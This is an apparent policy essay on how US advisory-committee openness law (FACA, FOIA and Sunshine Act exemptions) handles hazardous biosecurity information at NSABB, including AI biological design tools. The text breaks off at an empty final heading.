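# The Federal Advisory Committee Act and Hazardous Information in Biosecurity Advice

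## Public advice and information that is dangerous to publish

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) is a 1972 US law that governs groups of outsiders who advise federal agencies. These groups must meet in public, open their papers and include people with differing points of view. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, runs one such group, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). NSABB advises on biological research that could protect people from disease but could also help someone spread it. Congress wrote the Act's rules with a different concern in mind, but the board will eventually have to discuss information that is too dangerous to publish. Its most recent assignment, on the risks of AI models in biology, is likely to make that happen sooner.

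### What Congress wanted in 1972

By the early 1970s federal agencies had accumulated many advisory panels, and nobody had a reliable count of them. Congress heard two complaints. The first was that a company could get its own people onto the panel advising an agency on a coming rule it disliked. The panel could meet in private, and the public would see only the finished rule. The House committee that reported the Federal Advisory Committee Act warned that special interests could use their seats to promote private concerns. The second complaint was that panels outlived their purpose, cost money and were accountable to nobody in particular.

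Congress declared in the Act's opening findings that agencies should create advisory committees only when they are essential and end them once they have served their purpose. It also declared that Congress and the public should know how many committees there are, who sits on them, what they do and what they cost, and that committees should only advise, leaving the decisions to officials.

None of this was an objection to outside advice itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), by Meghan Stuessy, gives the usual case for such advice, which is that agencies gain expertise they lack and experts can debate controversial matters away from politics. The Act responded to the complaints by making the advice visible. An agency announces each meeting beforehand and lets the public in, and anyone may inspect the committee's minutes, reports and working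 papers. The membership must also be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents. These requirements reinforce each other, since an open meeting offers little reassurance if one industry holds every seat, and outsiders cannot check whether a panel is balanced if it meets in secret.

People who have served on advisory committees tend to value the record of their advice most. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, an NPR story from August 2026, the astrophysicist Kelly Holley-Bockelmann recalls that NASA sometimes ignored her committee's advice, but that the members still thought it important to put it on record. Under FACA, an agency can overrule its advisers, but it usually has to do so publicly.

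The Act lets an agency hold a closed session if it cites one of the ten exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, and withhold papers under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The default is still openness. That is easy to defend for most committees, because their public meetings can do no more harm than embarrass someone.

### A board for dual-use research

NSABB originated in a recommendation by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The committee's 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It dealt with dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus evades immunity may help a vaccine maker and, in principle, an attacker.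 The committee wanted reviewers to examine certain "experiments of concern" before they went ahead and a national board to advise on dual-use research. The government created NSABB that year, and the board first met on 30 June 2005.

Much of biology is dual-use to some degree, so oversight needs a narrower class, which officials call dual-use research of concern. *High Risk Research* (2026), from the GAO, the congressional audit office, describes it as life-science research reasonably expected to produce information, products or technologies that others could misapply, with a significant threat to public health, safety or national security. Locking up vials and licensing laboratories cannot contain information once someone publishes it.

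NSABB, a part-time committee, helped establish the label, and the government built its 2012 and 2014 policies around it. In 2016, according to GAO, the board proposed another term, "gain-of-function research of concern", for the small set of experiments that could give a pathogen the potential to cause a pandemic. Much of the vocabulary that policymakers in Washington use to debate risky biology therefore comes from the board.

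Since December 2022 the board has also had its own statute, 42 U.S.C. 283r. According to the text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§283r National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, the health secretary "shall" establish the board, which gives "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations" on the safety and security oversight of biomedical research. In a single sentence, the statute lists national security concerns, transparency and the public availability of information among the things the board should take into account, without ranking them.

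The board can only advise. It cannot stop an experiment, withdraw a grant or order a journal to hold back a paper. When it reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu behind closed doors in 2011, it could only make recommendations. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, and an NIH employee, the designated federal officer, approves every agenda and attends every meeting. The budget is about $147,000 a year plus a fifth of one employee's time. Officials can also dismiss members. In July 2014 they dismissed 11 of the 23 in a Sunday-night email, Begley and Morgan (2014) reported for Reuters, and two of the eleven said it came without warning.

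### The board in late 2026

Whether NSABB is in working order at present is harder to establish than it should be.

The Department of Health and Human Services ended 75 of its 273 advisory committees during 2025, according to *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a study of the government's committee database by the consumer group Public Citizen. Forty-nine of the 75 were at NIH, and most of those had scored grant applications. Michigan Public reports that the White House told NPR the committees it dissolved across the government were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", but gave no reasons for particular cases. Eliminating unnecessary committees was half the purpose of the Act when Congress passed it in 1972. Critics say the White House's description does not fit the committees that were ended.

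The Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), NSABB's nearest relative, was among them. It advised NIH on emerging biotechnologies and in 2019 took over from the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had overseen genetic engineering since the 1970s. Public Citizen says that NExTRAC ended in June 2025 and that the official reason was to save money. But NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists a meeting on 29 September, beginning with a "Recognition of NExTRAC Accomplishments". According to a STAT article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, the members presented two years of work on involving the public in clinical research, the NIH director praised it, and the panel learned that it would not meet again.

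In the same list, which reflects the database as of October 2025, Public Citizen does not mark NSABB as terminated or inactive, probably because abolishing it would take an act of Congress. NSABB's charter cites a law that requires the board. NExTRAC's charter, on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page, cites a law that only authorized the panel, and officials can close such a committee themselves. They can still let a required committee become inactive. The Food and Drug Administration wanted to end its Risk Communication Advisory Committee but needed Congress's approval, and it left the committee "administratively inactive" in the meantime.

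There are signs that the committee is dormant. The last meeting NIH lists was on 21 November 2024, and the roster shows five voting members out of a possible 25. The charter dates from 7 April 2024 and runs for two years unless NIH renews it, so it was due for renewal in April 2026. NIH announced an earlier renewal about two weeks ahead in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, with *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018). No such notice for 2026 has come to light, and NIH's page still carries the 2024 charter. The *National Biodefense Science Board Charter* from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, has a filing date of 14 August 2026, but it covers a different committee with a similar name.

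That evidence is only suggestive. Agencies neglect their web pages, and a missing notice does not prove that the charter lapsed. Long gaps between meetings are also normal for this board. NIH lists 28 meetings in its first two decades but none between May 2017 and January 2020, so two years without a meeting prove little. If the charter has lapsed, the statute would still require the board to exist, but FACA bars even a committee created by Congress from acting until it has a current charter on file.

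It is also unclear what the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) would work on now. Its latest assignment was to find ways to identify and reduce the risks of computational biology, including biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. That assignment was based on a 2024 research policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced that policy in July 2026 and does not mention NSABB. NIH's page lists no report from the AI working group.

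### Information hazards

The AI assignment asks the board, among other things, how to reduce "information hazards" from published research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*, and defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. This definition excludes lies and rumours, which cause harm by misleading people, but is broad enough to include spoiling the ending of a film. For biosecurity, only the hazards in his typology that involve someone who intends harm are relevant, and his account of how the information is conveyed is the useful part of that discussion.

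A data hazard is a specific, detailed piece of information that is harmful by itself, such as the code for a museum's alarm, which a thief could use directly. An idea hazard can be harmful without such detail. For example, if someone remarks that the museum's guards never open delivery crates leaving the building, anyone who hears it can work out how to smuggle something out.

An attention hazard adds even less, because it only draws notice to information that is already available. Suppose a museum's visitor leaflet has always shown a side door, but no thief has considered it until a newspaper runs a worried article about it. For a thief with a hundred possible approaches, learning where to look may be the most valuable help of all. A signalling hazard arises from conduct. If the museum posts a guard in front of a plain cupboard and the guard answers no questions, every visitor knows that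 the cupboard contains something worth guarding.

Bostrom lists other types too, and real cases mix them, but the differences matter to a committee that works in public. A clerk can remove an alarm code from the minutes, but removing a line does little about an attention hazard if the topic is already on the published agenda. A committee that clears the room whenever a certain subject comes up also draws attention to that subject.

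The museum example makes the problem look easier than it is, because everyone agrees on what an alarm code is for, while people often disagree about what a piece of biological information is for. Gregory Lewis and colleagues argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) that security practice in biology developed around dangerous materials and handles dangerous information poorly. In one of their cases, Australian researchers working on the control of mouse populations reported in 2001 that they had unexpectedly made a mouse virus much deadlier. A reviewer reading the proposal could easily have missed the hazard, because the researchers had not set out to get that result.

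In 2013 scientists described what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that would work against it. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the discoverers knew, but it also kept the information from people who might have made that finding sooner.

The added danger of publishing a finding comes from people who could use it but could not have worked it out themselves, and nobody knows how many of them there are. A well-funded state laboratory may already have the finding, and an amateur may lack the bench skills to use it. The benefit of publishing also varies, depending on whether and how quickly a weakness can be fixed. Software researchers routinely tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish it once a fix is ready, and a patch can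 reach most computers in weeks. Developing a vaccine and getting it into people takes far longer, and some weaknesses of the human body may have no fix. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend considering the hazard before the experiment, asking how much a result would help good and bad actors, and choosing the form of disclosure that most favours the good ones.

Withholding information also does harm, and not only by slowing science. In January 2026, GAO criticized the health department for telling the public too little about how it reviews risky pathogen research. The department reported the number of higher-risk projects, and the measures taken to make them safer, only to other federal bodies. These facts would help the public judge whether the oversight is any good, and most of them seem unlikely to help an attacker. An agency that would rather not answer questions can use biosecurity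 as an excuse, and FACA was meant to break roughly that habit.

### Legal categories and actual danger

Suppose NSABB's staff write a two-page summary for the members, based on five published papers. In it, they point out that the papers, combined with an AI model anyone can use, make one kind of misuse easier than experts had assumed. Every fact in the summary is already public. No agency has classified it and no company owns it. Most virologists would learn little from it, but a person with some training and bad intentions might learn which of many directions to try first.

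A supplier's confidential price list for laboratory freezers could hardly hurt anyone, but an agency has a recognized ground for keeping it private because it is commercial information.

Congress wrote the exemptions as a list of categories, and officials can close a session or withhold a paper only if the contents fit one of them, regardless of what a reader could do with the information. One category does involve a judgment about consequences, since officials classify information because they expect its disclosure to damage national security. But they can classify only what the government controls, and most work in biology, like most work in AI, happens outside its control. The price list fits a category, while the summary, which is much more dangerous, may fit none.

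## What an advisory committee must disclose before, during and after a meeting

If NIH decides to put that two-page summary before the board at its next meeting, a series of disclosures must follow, most of them required by section 10 of the Act, now 5 U.S.C. 1009. The section takes up only one page in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972), and the detail is in regulations that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property and purchasing agency, writes for every federal advisory committee. GSA (2025) announced in April 2025 that it would revise a version only a year old, and that December it replaced the entire text. Older guides are therefore wrong about how much notice the public gets before a meeting.

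### The notice

An agency must announce each meeting in the Federal Register. The current rules, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), require the notice to appear at least seven calendar days before the meeting. In 2023, the Congressional Research Service gave the minimum as 15 days. The General Services Administration shortened the period in a large deregulatory rule, *Federal Management Regulation* (2025). In that rule, the agency described its changes to the committee rules as streamlining and greater accountability, but did not mention the shorter notice.

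The agency must state in the notice when, where and why the committee will meet, how to get the meeting materials, how to send comments and whom to contact. It must also summarize the agenda or list the topics. If it plans to close a session, it must give the reasons and cite the Sunshine Act exemption it relies on.

Agencies have a lot of freedom in how they word these disclosures. The Defense Department's Threat Reduction Advisory Committee, which advises on weapons of mass destruction, held a two-day meeting in May 2017 at which every discussion was classified. The department's public notice, *Threat Reduction Advisory Committee; Notice of Closed Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2017), still listed an intelligence briefing on North Korea, Russia and emerging chemical threats, followed by discussions of studies of Russia and China. It also named several of the briefers and the buildings.

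NIH took the opposite approach in December 2011, while NSABB was reviewing the H5N1 papers. NIH's *Notice of Meeting* (2011) gives the entire agenda for a 90-minute closed session as "To review confidential information", which is hardly a summary. It properly describes the open session that followed, on codes of conduct for scientists. NIH published the notice three days before the meeting, instead of the 15 days then required. It explained that the health department wanted the board to meet as soon as possible because the matter was time-sensitive. A reader could still tell from the notice that something urgent and secret had come up.

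The Act allows NSABB to meet without any notice only if the President determines that national security requires it. GSA's regulations do not describe how that would work. They cover notice of less than seven days, which the President can permit for national security and an agency head for exceptional circumstances. In either case, the agency must publish its reasons in the notice. The health secretary can therefore shorten the notice period for an NSABB meeting but cannot waive notice altogether.

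### The papers

The records rule, 5 U.S.C. 1009(b), covers reports, transcripts, minutes, working papers, drafts, studies, agendas and any other document "made available to or prepared for or by" the committee. The public may inspect and copy these until the committee ceases to exist. The rule applies to the two-page summary once the members receive it, and GSA's regulations encourage agencies to post such materials online by then.

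In 1991 a food safety newsletter, Food Chemical News, was covering a committee that advised on the running of the Food and Drug Administration. Its reporter asked for two drafts of the committee's final report before the members met to discuss them. The committee's executive director refused and announced that all such requests should go to the health department's Freedom of Information Office, a step the department was trying to add. The newsletter sued. By the time the case reached the federal appeals court in Washington, the committee had issued its report and no longer existed.

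In *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1992), the government argued that the department could choose to require a FOIA request for every committee paper in the future. Judge Harry Edwards of the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument. An agency must make non-exempt papers available without a request and, whenever practicable, before or on the day of the meeting. Otherwise, he reasoned, people could attend a meeting without being able to follow the discussion. GSA's regulations now also bar agencies from requiring FOIA requests for these papers.

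The court left one exception that matters for hazardous material. If the agency reasonably claims that a paper is exempt, anyone who wants it must file a FOIA request and contest the exemption. The meeting can go ahead in the meantime, so a reasonable claim is enough to withhold the paper from the public on the day of the meeting.

NIH would struggle to justify withholding the summary, because none of FOIA's nine exemptions covers public facts that become dangerous when someone puts them together. Exemption 1, for properly classified information, and exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential business information, plainly do not fit. Exemption 3 would apply only if Congress had passed another law protecting this kind of paper. Exemption 7 includes records whose release could endanger someone's life, but only if the government compiled them for law enforcement. Other exemptions protect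 personal privacy, bank examinations and maps of wells.

That leaves exemption 5, which covers memorandums within or between agencies that an agency would not have to hand over in a lawsuit. Agencies use it to protect frank internal advice, and a committee's unfinished drafts seem to be the kind of document it was meant to cover. The Attorney General's Commission on Pornography relied on it in 1986 when the American Civil Liberties Union sued for its drafts and working papers, but the commission settled and released them.

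Two years later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel opinion *Disclosure of Advisory Committee Deliberative Materials* (1988) settled the executive branch's position that exemption 5 does not generally protect what a committee writes or what others write for it. Congress had expressly listed drafts and working papers among the documents to disclose, and a broad reading of exemption 5 would have removed them from that list. The exemption also applies only to papers within or between agencies, and an advisory committee is neither an agency nor part of one. It consists of outsiders whose judgment the Act is supposed to keep independent. The opinion also cites the debates of 1972, when sponsors of the bill spoke of letting the public contribute while a committee was still deliberating. The General Services Administration takes the same view in its guidance to agencies, *Public Access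 to Records (FACA)*.

The opinion leaves agencies two ways to keep deliberative papers private. A privileged document that an agency has written for its own purposes stays privileged when the agency shares it with a committee. And the records rule does not reach papers by committee staff, or by a subgroup doing preparatory work, that the full committee never uses. (The lawyers warned against using subcommittees to evade the Act.)

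Whether exemption 5 protects the summary therefore depends partly on who writes it. If a member drafts it for the board, the exemption does not apply. If NIH officials write it while deciding on a policy of their own and then share it, they have a better case for withholding it, though not a strong one, because the privilege protects advice and recommendations and the summary is mostly published facts.

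### In the room

The committee cannot meet without its designated federal officer, who must stay for the whole meeting. Members of the public may watch, in person or online, but may speak only if the agency's guidelines allow it. Anyone may send the committee a written statement at any time, whether or not it concerns a particular meeting.

The shorter notice period has made it harder to submit statements in time. The Defense Department asked for comments on agenda topics at least five business days before its 2017 meeting. If a committee kept this deadline but gave only seven calendar days' notice, then in a week without holidays comments would be due the day the notice appeared.

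During an open session on general AI policy, a board member trying to be helpful might begin to explain which tool makes which kind of misuse easier. The officer cannot close the session on the spot, because GSA's regulations require the officer to request closure from the agency head early enough for a decision before the meeting notice is published. The officer can adjourn the meeting whenever that is in the public interest, but by then the people watching have heard the start of the explanation and can tell which remark prompted the adjournment.

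Some gatherings do not count as meetings. Members may gather without notice or an audience to collect information, analyse facts or deal with administrative matters, provided they do not deliberate. Outsiders cannot easily check whether members have deliberated. The Congressional Research Service reports critics' concern that this exception, combined with email, might let a committee do its substantive work in private.

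### The minutes

A committee must keep minutes of every meeting, open or closed. The minutes must list who was present, including staff, agency employees and any member of the public who made a statement. They must accurately describe each matter the committee discussed and its resolution, and include copies of the reports and other materials the committee received, issued or approved. The chair must certify the minutes within 90 days. GSA encourages agencies to post them online but does not require it.

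NSABB's meeting of 28 February 2022, its first in two years, illustrates how much a committee puts on record. NIH's event page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) Meeting* (2022), links to the notice, webcast, agenda, minutes, slides and public comments. The minutes of the 67-minute online meeting (NSABB, 2022) show that all 16 members attended, list their positions and employers, and set out the board's new assignment point by point. Their certification is dated 27 May, 88 days after the meeting.

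The minutes also attribute remarks to individuals. Mark Denison of Vanderbilt University called the policy on research with enhanced pandemic pathogens inadequate because it excluded vaccine and surveillance work but did not address antivirals. Pamela Silver of Harvard asked whether the board would look at how particular grants were approved, and the chair, Gerald Parker, replied that it would examine policies, not individual grants. Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University said that scientists had struggled to get certain reagents and toxins in the United States, and that some had moved their laboratories abroad.

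None of this would help anyone make a weapon. It is valuable because readers can see which members found the rules too weak and which feared driving research away, and can compare those concerns with the board's eventual advice.

Under the same standard, the minutes of a closed session on the two-page summary would have to describe each kind of misuse the members discussed, and the summary itself would be attached. An agency that closes a session because the discussion is dangerous must still create a written account of it, and that account is a committee record like any other.

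### Closing a room and withholding a paper

When an agency closes a session, it lifts only two of the duties in section 1009: to let the public attend, and to let them appear or file statements. GSA's regulations still allow anyone to submit written statements, and the Defense Department invited them for its wholly classified meeting. The notice, records and minutes are still required. The agency head must also put the reasons for the closure in writing and give a copy to anyone who asks, and the committee must issue a report at least once a year summarizing its activities.

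The agency needs a separate legal ground to withhold a paper used in the closed session. The original Act let agencies close a meeting for any reason that FOIA recognized for withholding a document. In 1976 Congress adopted the Sunshine Act's exemptions for meetings and kept FOIA's for papers. The two lists overlap a good deal. Both cover classified information, so the Defense Department could keep the public out and withhold classified slides for the same reason.

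In December 2011, NIH closed an NSABB conference call to the public under exemption 9(B) of the Sunshine Act, which covers disclosures likely to frustrate a proposed agency action. FOIA has no such exemption, so this ground alone could not justify withholding any of the committee's documents.

In 1976 Congress dropped exemption 5 as a reason for closing meetings but kept it as a reason for withholding documents. NIH might therefore be entitled to withhold a privileged memorandum it had shared with the board but have no ground for closing the session where members discussed it.

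### What outsiders can learn from a closed session

Even if NIH found valid grounds for closing the meeting and withholding the documents, outsiders would learn something from the exemption it cited and the attendance list. Citing the exemption for classified information, for example, would reveal that the government already regards the subject as a national security matter. If the minutes named a visiting scientist from a company with one well-known biological design tool, a reader could guess which tool the board had discussed, and NIH could remove the name only if a FOIA exemption allowed it.

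The notice is the harder problem, because no FOIA exemption applies to it and because officials have to describe the topic before the members have met to consider whether describing it is dangerous. Six days before another classified meeting of the Threat Reduction Advisory Committee, Bertuca (2019), in *Threat reduction committee to hold classified meeting on chemical weapons*, used the Federal Register notice to tell readers of a defence newsletter what the members would discuss. The attention probably did no harm, because the subject was the future of the chemical and biological weapons treaties, but similar attention to a notice about a hazardous method could.

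Vague wording helps only while the public doesn't know the subject. By March 2012 the dispute over the H5N1 papers was public, and KFF Health News' *National Biosecurity Panel To Hold Closed-Door Meeting On Bird Flu Research* (2012) identified the manuscripts NSABB would review in a closed meeting that week.

A broad topic, however, reveals very little. The National Academies, a private body that advises the government and follows its own disclosure rules, scheduled a partly closed committee meeting for September 2026 as part of a study publicly titled *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026). With that title already public, a malicious reader would learn almost nothing new from a notice of a closed NSABB session on "AI and biosecurity". But if NIH named the type of tool and the type of misuse, as the Defense Department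 named countries and threats in 2017, it would publish the line of the two-page summary most useful to that reader a week before the board could advise against doing so.

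## Closing a session under the Sunshine Act exemptions

If NIH wants to discuss the two-page summary in a closed session, NSABB's designated federal officer must send the head of the agency a request that cites at least one of the ten exemptions in the Sunshine Act. The agency head or a delegate then decides, without a vote by the board's members. A member who thinks a topic is too dangerous for an open session can only ask the officer to make the request.

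Congress wrote the Sunshine Act for agencies run by several presidential appointees, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which studies how federal agencies work, counts about 50 such agencies in its guide *Government in the Sunshine Act*. These agencies can close a meeting only if a majority of their whole membership votes on the record to do so. Within a day of the vote, the agency must publish each member's vote, a full explanation and a list of everyone it expects to attend. Its chief lawyer must publicly certify that an exemption applies, and the agency must usually keep a complete transcript or recording. FACA adopts the exemptions but not this procedure, so an advisory committee needs only the agency head's written determination and detailed minutes.

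In 1979, the Senate considered a Carter administration request to let the commission investigating the Three Mile Island reactor accident close its own meetings in certain circumstances. The Department of Justice's *Three Mile Island Commission* (1979) quotes Senator Edward Kennedy, the bill's sponsor, explaining that he and his colleagues had removed the provision because a commission should not be able to shut the public out without approval from the President or an agency head. Requiring that approval protects the public from a committee that prefers to work in private, but offers less protection from an agency that wants to keep its advisers' criticism quiet.

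Agencies also face fewer internal checks than they once did. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) included a review by the agency's general counsel of every request to close a meeting. The current regulations in the eCFR omit this step, though agency lawyers presumably still read many of these requests. In 2023 the General Services Administration proposed telling agencies to close as few meetings as possible (*Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management*, Federal Register, 2023). The current text calls for transparency and timeliness but does not include that instruction.

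The agency head may close only the part of a meeting that qualifies for an exemption. In 1988 the National Economic Commission, which was advising on the federal budget deficit, planned a private working session for 1 p.m. on 29 November. Its chairs asked to close the meeting from 11 a.m., and the responsible official agreed. In *Public Citizen v. National Economic Com'n* (1989), Judge Joyce Hens Green of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia could find no description of what the commission would do in the two extra hours. She took this as a sign that the commission presumed it could meet in private, although the law presumes that meetings are open. If NIH closed a session on the two-page summary, it would still have to hold the rest of that day's agenda in public.

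An agency may close a session that falls under an exemption, but it can also open the session if it decides that the public interest calls for that. Outsiders have little recourse if the agency decides otherwise, because a federal appeals court held in 1986 that judges cannot review that decision. Judges can review whether the exemption applies, and the agency has to prove that it does.

The committee's yearly summary of its activities must include whatever would inform the public, within the limits of FOIA's exemptions. For a session on a hazardous method, the summary could be limited to the general subject and the advice. A copy of the summary goes to the Library of Congress.

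### The 1976 amendment

While FOIA's exemptions still governed meetings, officials often used exemption 5, which covers frank internal advice, to close them. In *Nader v. Dunlop*, they defended closing the meetings of three committees, two on the food industry and one on health, because each meeting "would consist of an exchange of opinions". Every advisory committee exchanges opinions, so that reasoning would have let an agency close almost any meeting. *Aviation Consumer Action Project v. C Washburn* concerned a narrower use of the exemption. In 1973 the chairman of a Commerce Department tourism advisory board sought to close the part of a meeting in which members would discuss an internal memorandum about the government's plans.

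Congress changed the rule in 1976 through a House floor amendment to the Sunshine bill. The amendment's supporters argued that FOIA's exemptions were written for documents and that a law about meetings needed exemptions written for meetings. The conference committee also objected to exemption 5 itself. According to the Justice Department's 1979 opinion, the conferees thought that an exemption for the government's internal deliberations should not be used to close discussions "with and among outside advisers".

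While the bill was before Congress, several agencies complained that it had no equivalent of FOIA's exemption 5, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Common Cause v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982). Congress still left the exemption out because it wanted the public to see how officials reached a decision as well as what they decided.

The National Economic Commission sought to close its meetings. Its chairs, Drew Lewis and Robert Strauss, told Judge Green that government economists would answer questions more frankly in private, that members with opposing views could bargain only in private, and that stray remarks might unsettle financial markets. She had already blocked their first closed meeting on 9 December 1988. Two days later, both men discussed on national television the spending cuts and taxes the commission was considering, which weakened their argument about markets. The judge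 accepted that the commission might find its work easier in private, but ruled that this was not a legal ground for closing its meetings.

The same reasoning applies to NSABB. A virologist whose laboratory depends on NIH grants may hesitate to criticize NIH's policies in an open meeting, and the board may get worse advice as a result. Congress accepted that risk in 1976, so NIH needs a reason to close a meeting that is based on the information the members will discuss.

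### The ten exemptions

The text appears in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. An agency may close part of a meeting if it properly determines that the discussion is likely to involve or disclose:

1. information that officials have properly classified, under an executive order, in the interests of national defence or foreign policy;
2. matters that relate solely to an agency's internal personnel rules and practices;
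3. matters that another statute, apart from FOIA, specifically exempts from disclosure;
4. trade secrets, or privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person;
5. an accusation that someone committed a crime, or a formal censure;
6. personal information whose disclosure would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy;
7. investigatory records compiled for law enforcement, where disclosure would do one of six listed kinds of harm;
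8. reports on banks and other financial institutions by or for their regulators;
9. information whose premature disclosure would (A) cause financial speculation or endanger a financial institution, if the agency is a financial regulator, or (B) be likely to significantly frustrate a proposed action, for any agency;
10. subpoenas, lawsuits, arbitration and certain formal hearings.

Congress wrote the Sunshine Act exemptions to fit the work of regulators, and half of them have little to do with a scientific board. Only exemption 7 mentions danger to anyone's life or physical safety, and it does so only for law enforcement personnel.

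### Why most closed meetings are grant reviews

Agencies often close advisory meetings. The health department's committees held an average of 255 open meetings a year in the ten years before 2025, and 91 in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a reprint of an analysis that Nature published in April 2026. The number of open meetings averaged a little over 9% of the number of closed ones in those ten years and was 4% in 2025, which implies more than 2,000 closed meetings a year.

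Nearly all of these closed sessions are for grant review. NIH sends applications to panels of outside scientists, which are advisory committees under the Act. One notice in the Federal Register (2026) announces twelve closed meetings, on subjects from cancer prevention to imaging technology, all beginning on 25 June. Every agenda reads "To review and evaluate grant applications". NIH cites exemptions 4 and 6 for all twelve, because an application may describe a patentable invention and because reviewers discuss the researchers who would do the work. If competitors could attend, applicants would have good reason to leave out their best ideas.

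One of the twelve panels reviews research on how bacteria interact with their hosts. If an application to that panel contained a dangerous idea, the reviewers could discuss it in private, but only because NIH was protecting the applicant's patent rights and privacy. If the applicant had already published the idea, exemption 4 would no longer cover it.

Nature interprets the falling ratio as a shift towards closed meetings even outside grant review. That may be right, but the ratio would also fall if committees that used to meet in public stopped meeting while the grant panels continued. In 2025, officials disbanded many committees, and Nature reports that the NIH leadership did not convene its own director's advisory committee, which still exists. The public lost access to most of the discussions it could previously watch, but the figures do not show how many of them were held in closed meetings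 and how many did not take place.

### Classified information

Exemption 1 applies only to information that officials have properly classified under secrecy criteria set by an executive order. It works well for the Defense Department's Threat Reduction Advisory Committee, whose subject matter is often already classified. It would be the obvious choice for a biosecurity board, but officials cannot use it merely because they consider a topic sensitive.

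Executive Order 13526, issued by President Obama in December 2009, sets out the criteria for classifying information. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it for the government or otherwise controls it. The information must also fall under one of several listed subjects, which include weapons of mass destruction, and an official with classification authority must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The order normally doesn't cover the work of a biologist funded by a private foundation, or of a company training a model on its own computers, because the government doesn't control that information. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research information that is not clearly related to national security. The word "clearly" leaves room for argument,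 since some experiments on dangerous viruses have an obvious connection to national security.

Government-funded research is a harder case, because an agency could say that a scientist produced the results on its behalf. President Reagan addressed this in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he signed in September 1985. It concerns fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, those results should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify them if national security requires control. An agency should decide whether to classify them before it awards the grant. Scientists may report unclassified results of federally funded research unless a statute restricts them.

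NSDD-189 concerns the restrictions agencies place on researchers and does not prevent NIH from closing a meeting. It affects the board indirectly, because most federally funded biology is unclassified from the start and NIH can therefore seldom cite exemption 1 to close a discussion of it.

A president can revise or revoke both documents without asking Congress. Exemption 1 refers to "an Executive order" without naming one, so a president who widened the criteria for classification would also widen the grounds for closing a meeting.

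### Statutes that require secrecy

Exemption 3 covers information that Congress has protected in another law. That law must leave officials no discretion to disclose the information, set criteria for withholding it, or identify the types of matter to withhold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that a 1921 law on the federal budget implied that budget discussions should be confidential. The D.C. Circuit applied the test strictly and rejected the argument because the law did not mention confidentiality.

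For biology, the most relevant statute covers select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates because they could pose a severe threat to public health. A provision that Congress passed in 2002, 42 U.S.C. 262a(h), bars the Department of Health and Human Services and certain other agencies from releasing specified records under FOIA. Those records include registration and transfer records that would identify which laboratory holds which agent, details of the security measures at a particular site, and notifications of a theft, loss or release.

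If NSABB wanted to examine the locks and alarms at a named laboratory, NIH would have a good case for closing that part of the meeting. A challenger might point out that the provision restricts disclosure under FOIA and does not mention meetings, but it would be odd if officials had to discuss in public the details they must withhold from FOIA requesters. The provision does not help with the two-page summary, because it protects facts about who has a pathogen, where they keep it and how they guard it, but not what scientists have learned about the pathogen or what an AI model could help someone do with it.

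NSABB's own statute would probably fail as a basis for closing meetings, for the same reason as the budget law. It mentions national security but does not identify anything that officials should withhold. The D.C. Circuit did uphold a regulation in 1992 under which a nuclear safety board had read its own statute as allowing closed meetings, according to ACUS. Congress could fill the gap for NSABB by protecting a defined class of biological information, much as it has protected unclassified details of how nuclear plants guard their reactors.

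### A company's unreleased test results

Suppose a company has tested how much more a novice can do in the laboratory with its newest AI model than with other available tools, a difference known as uplift. The company offers the unpublished results to NIH in confidence. NIH could probably close the part of the meeting in which the board discusses them, because exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from "a person", which in federal administrative law includes companies.

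Exemption 4 is the one most likely to help a board that studies AI, but it protects the company's commercial interests. NIH could not use it to close a discussion of alarming results that the company had published to show how carefully it tests, but could use it for unpublished results that were reassuring and harmless but useful to a competitor. The exemption would not normally cover the government's own tests of the same model, except for any company secrets they contained, because the government did not obtain those results from anyone.

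It also gives the company some control over what the board hears, because the company can choose which results to offer and can decline to share them unless the session is private. Members would then receive evidence about a product's safety from its maker, with no independent scientists in the audience to object if the test was badly designed. This is close to what worried Congress in 1972. NIH could reduce the problem by inviting outside experts to the closed session, if the company agreed to let them see the results.

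### Frustrating a proposed action

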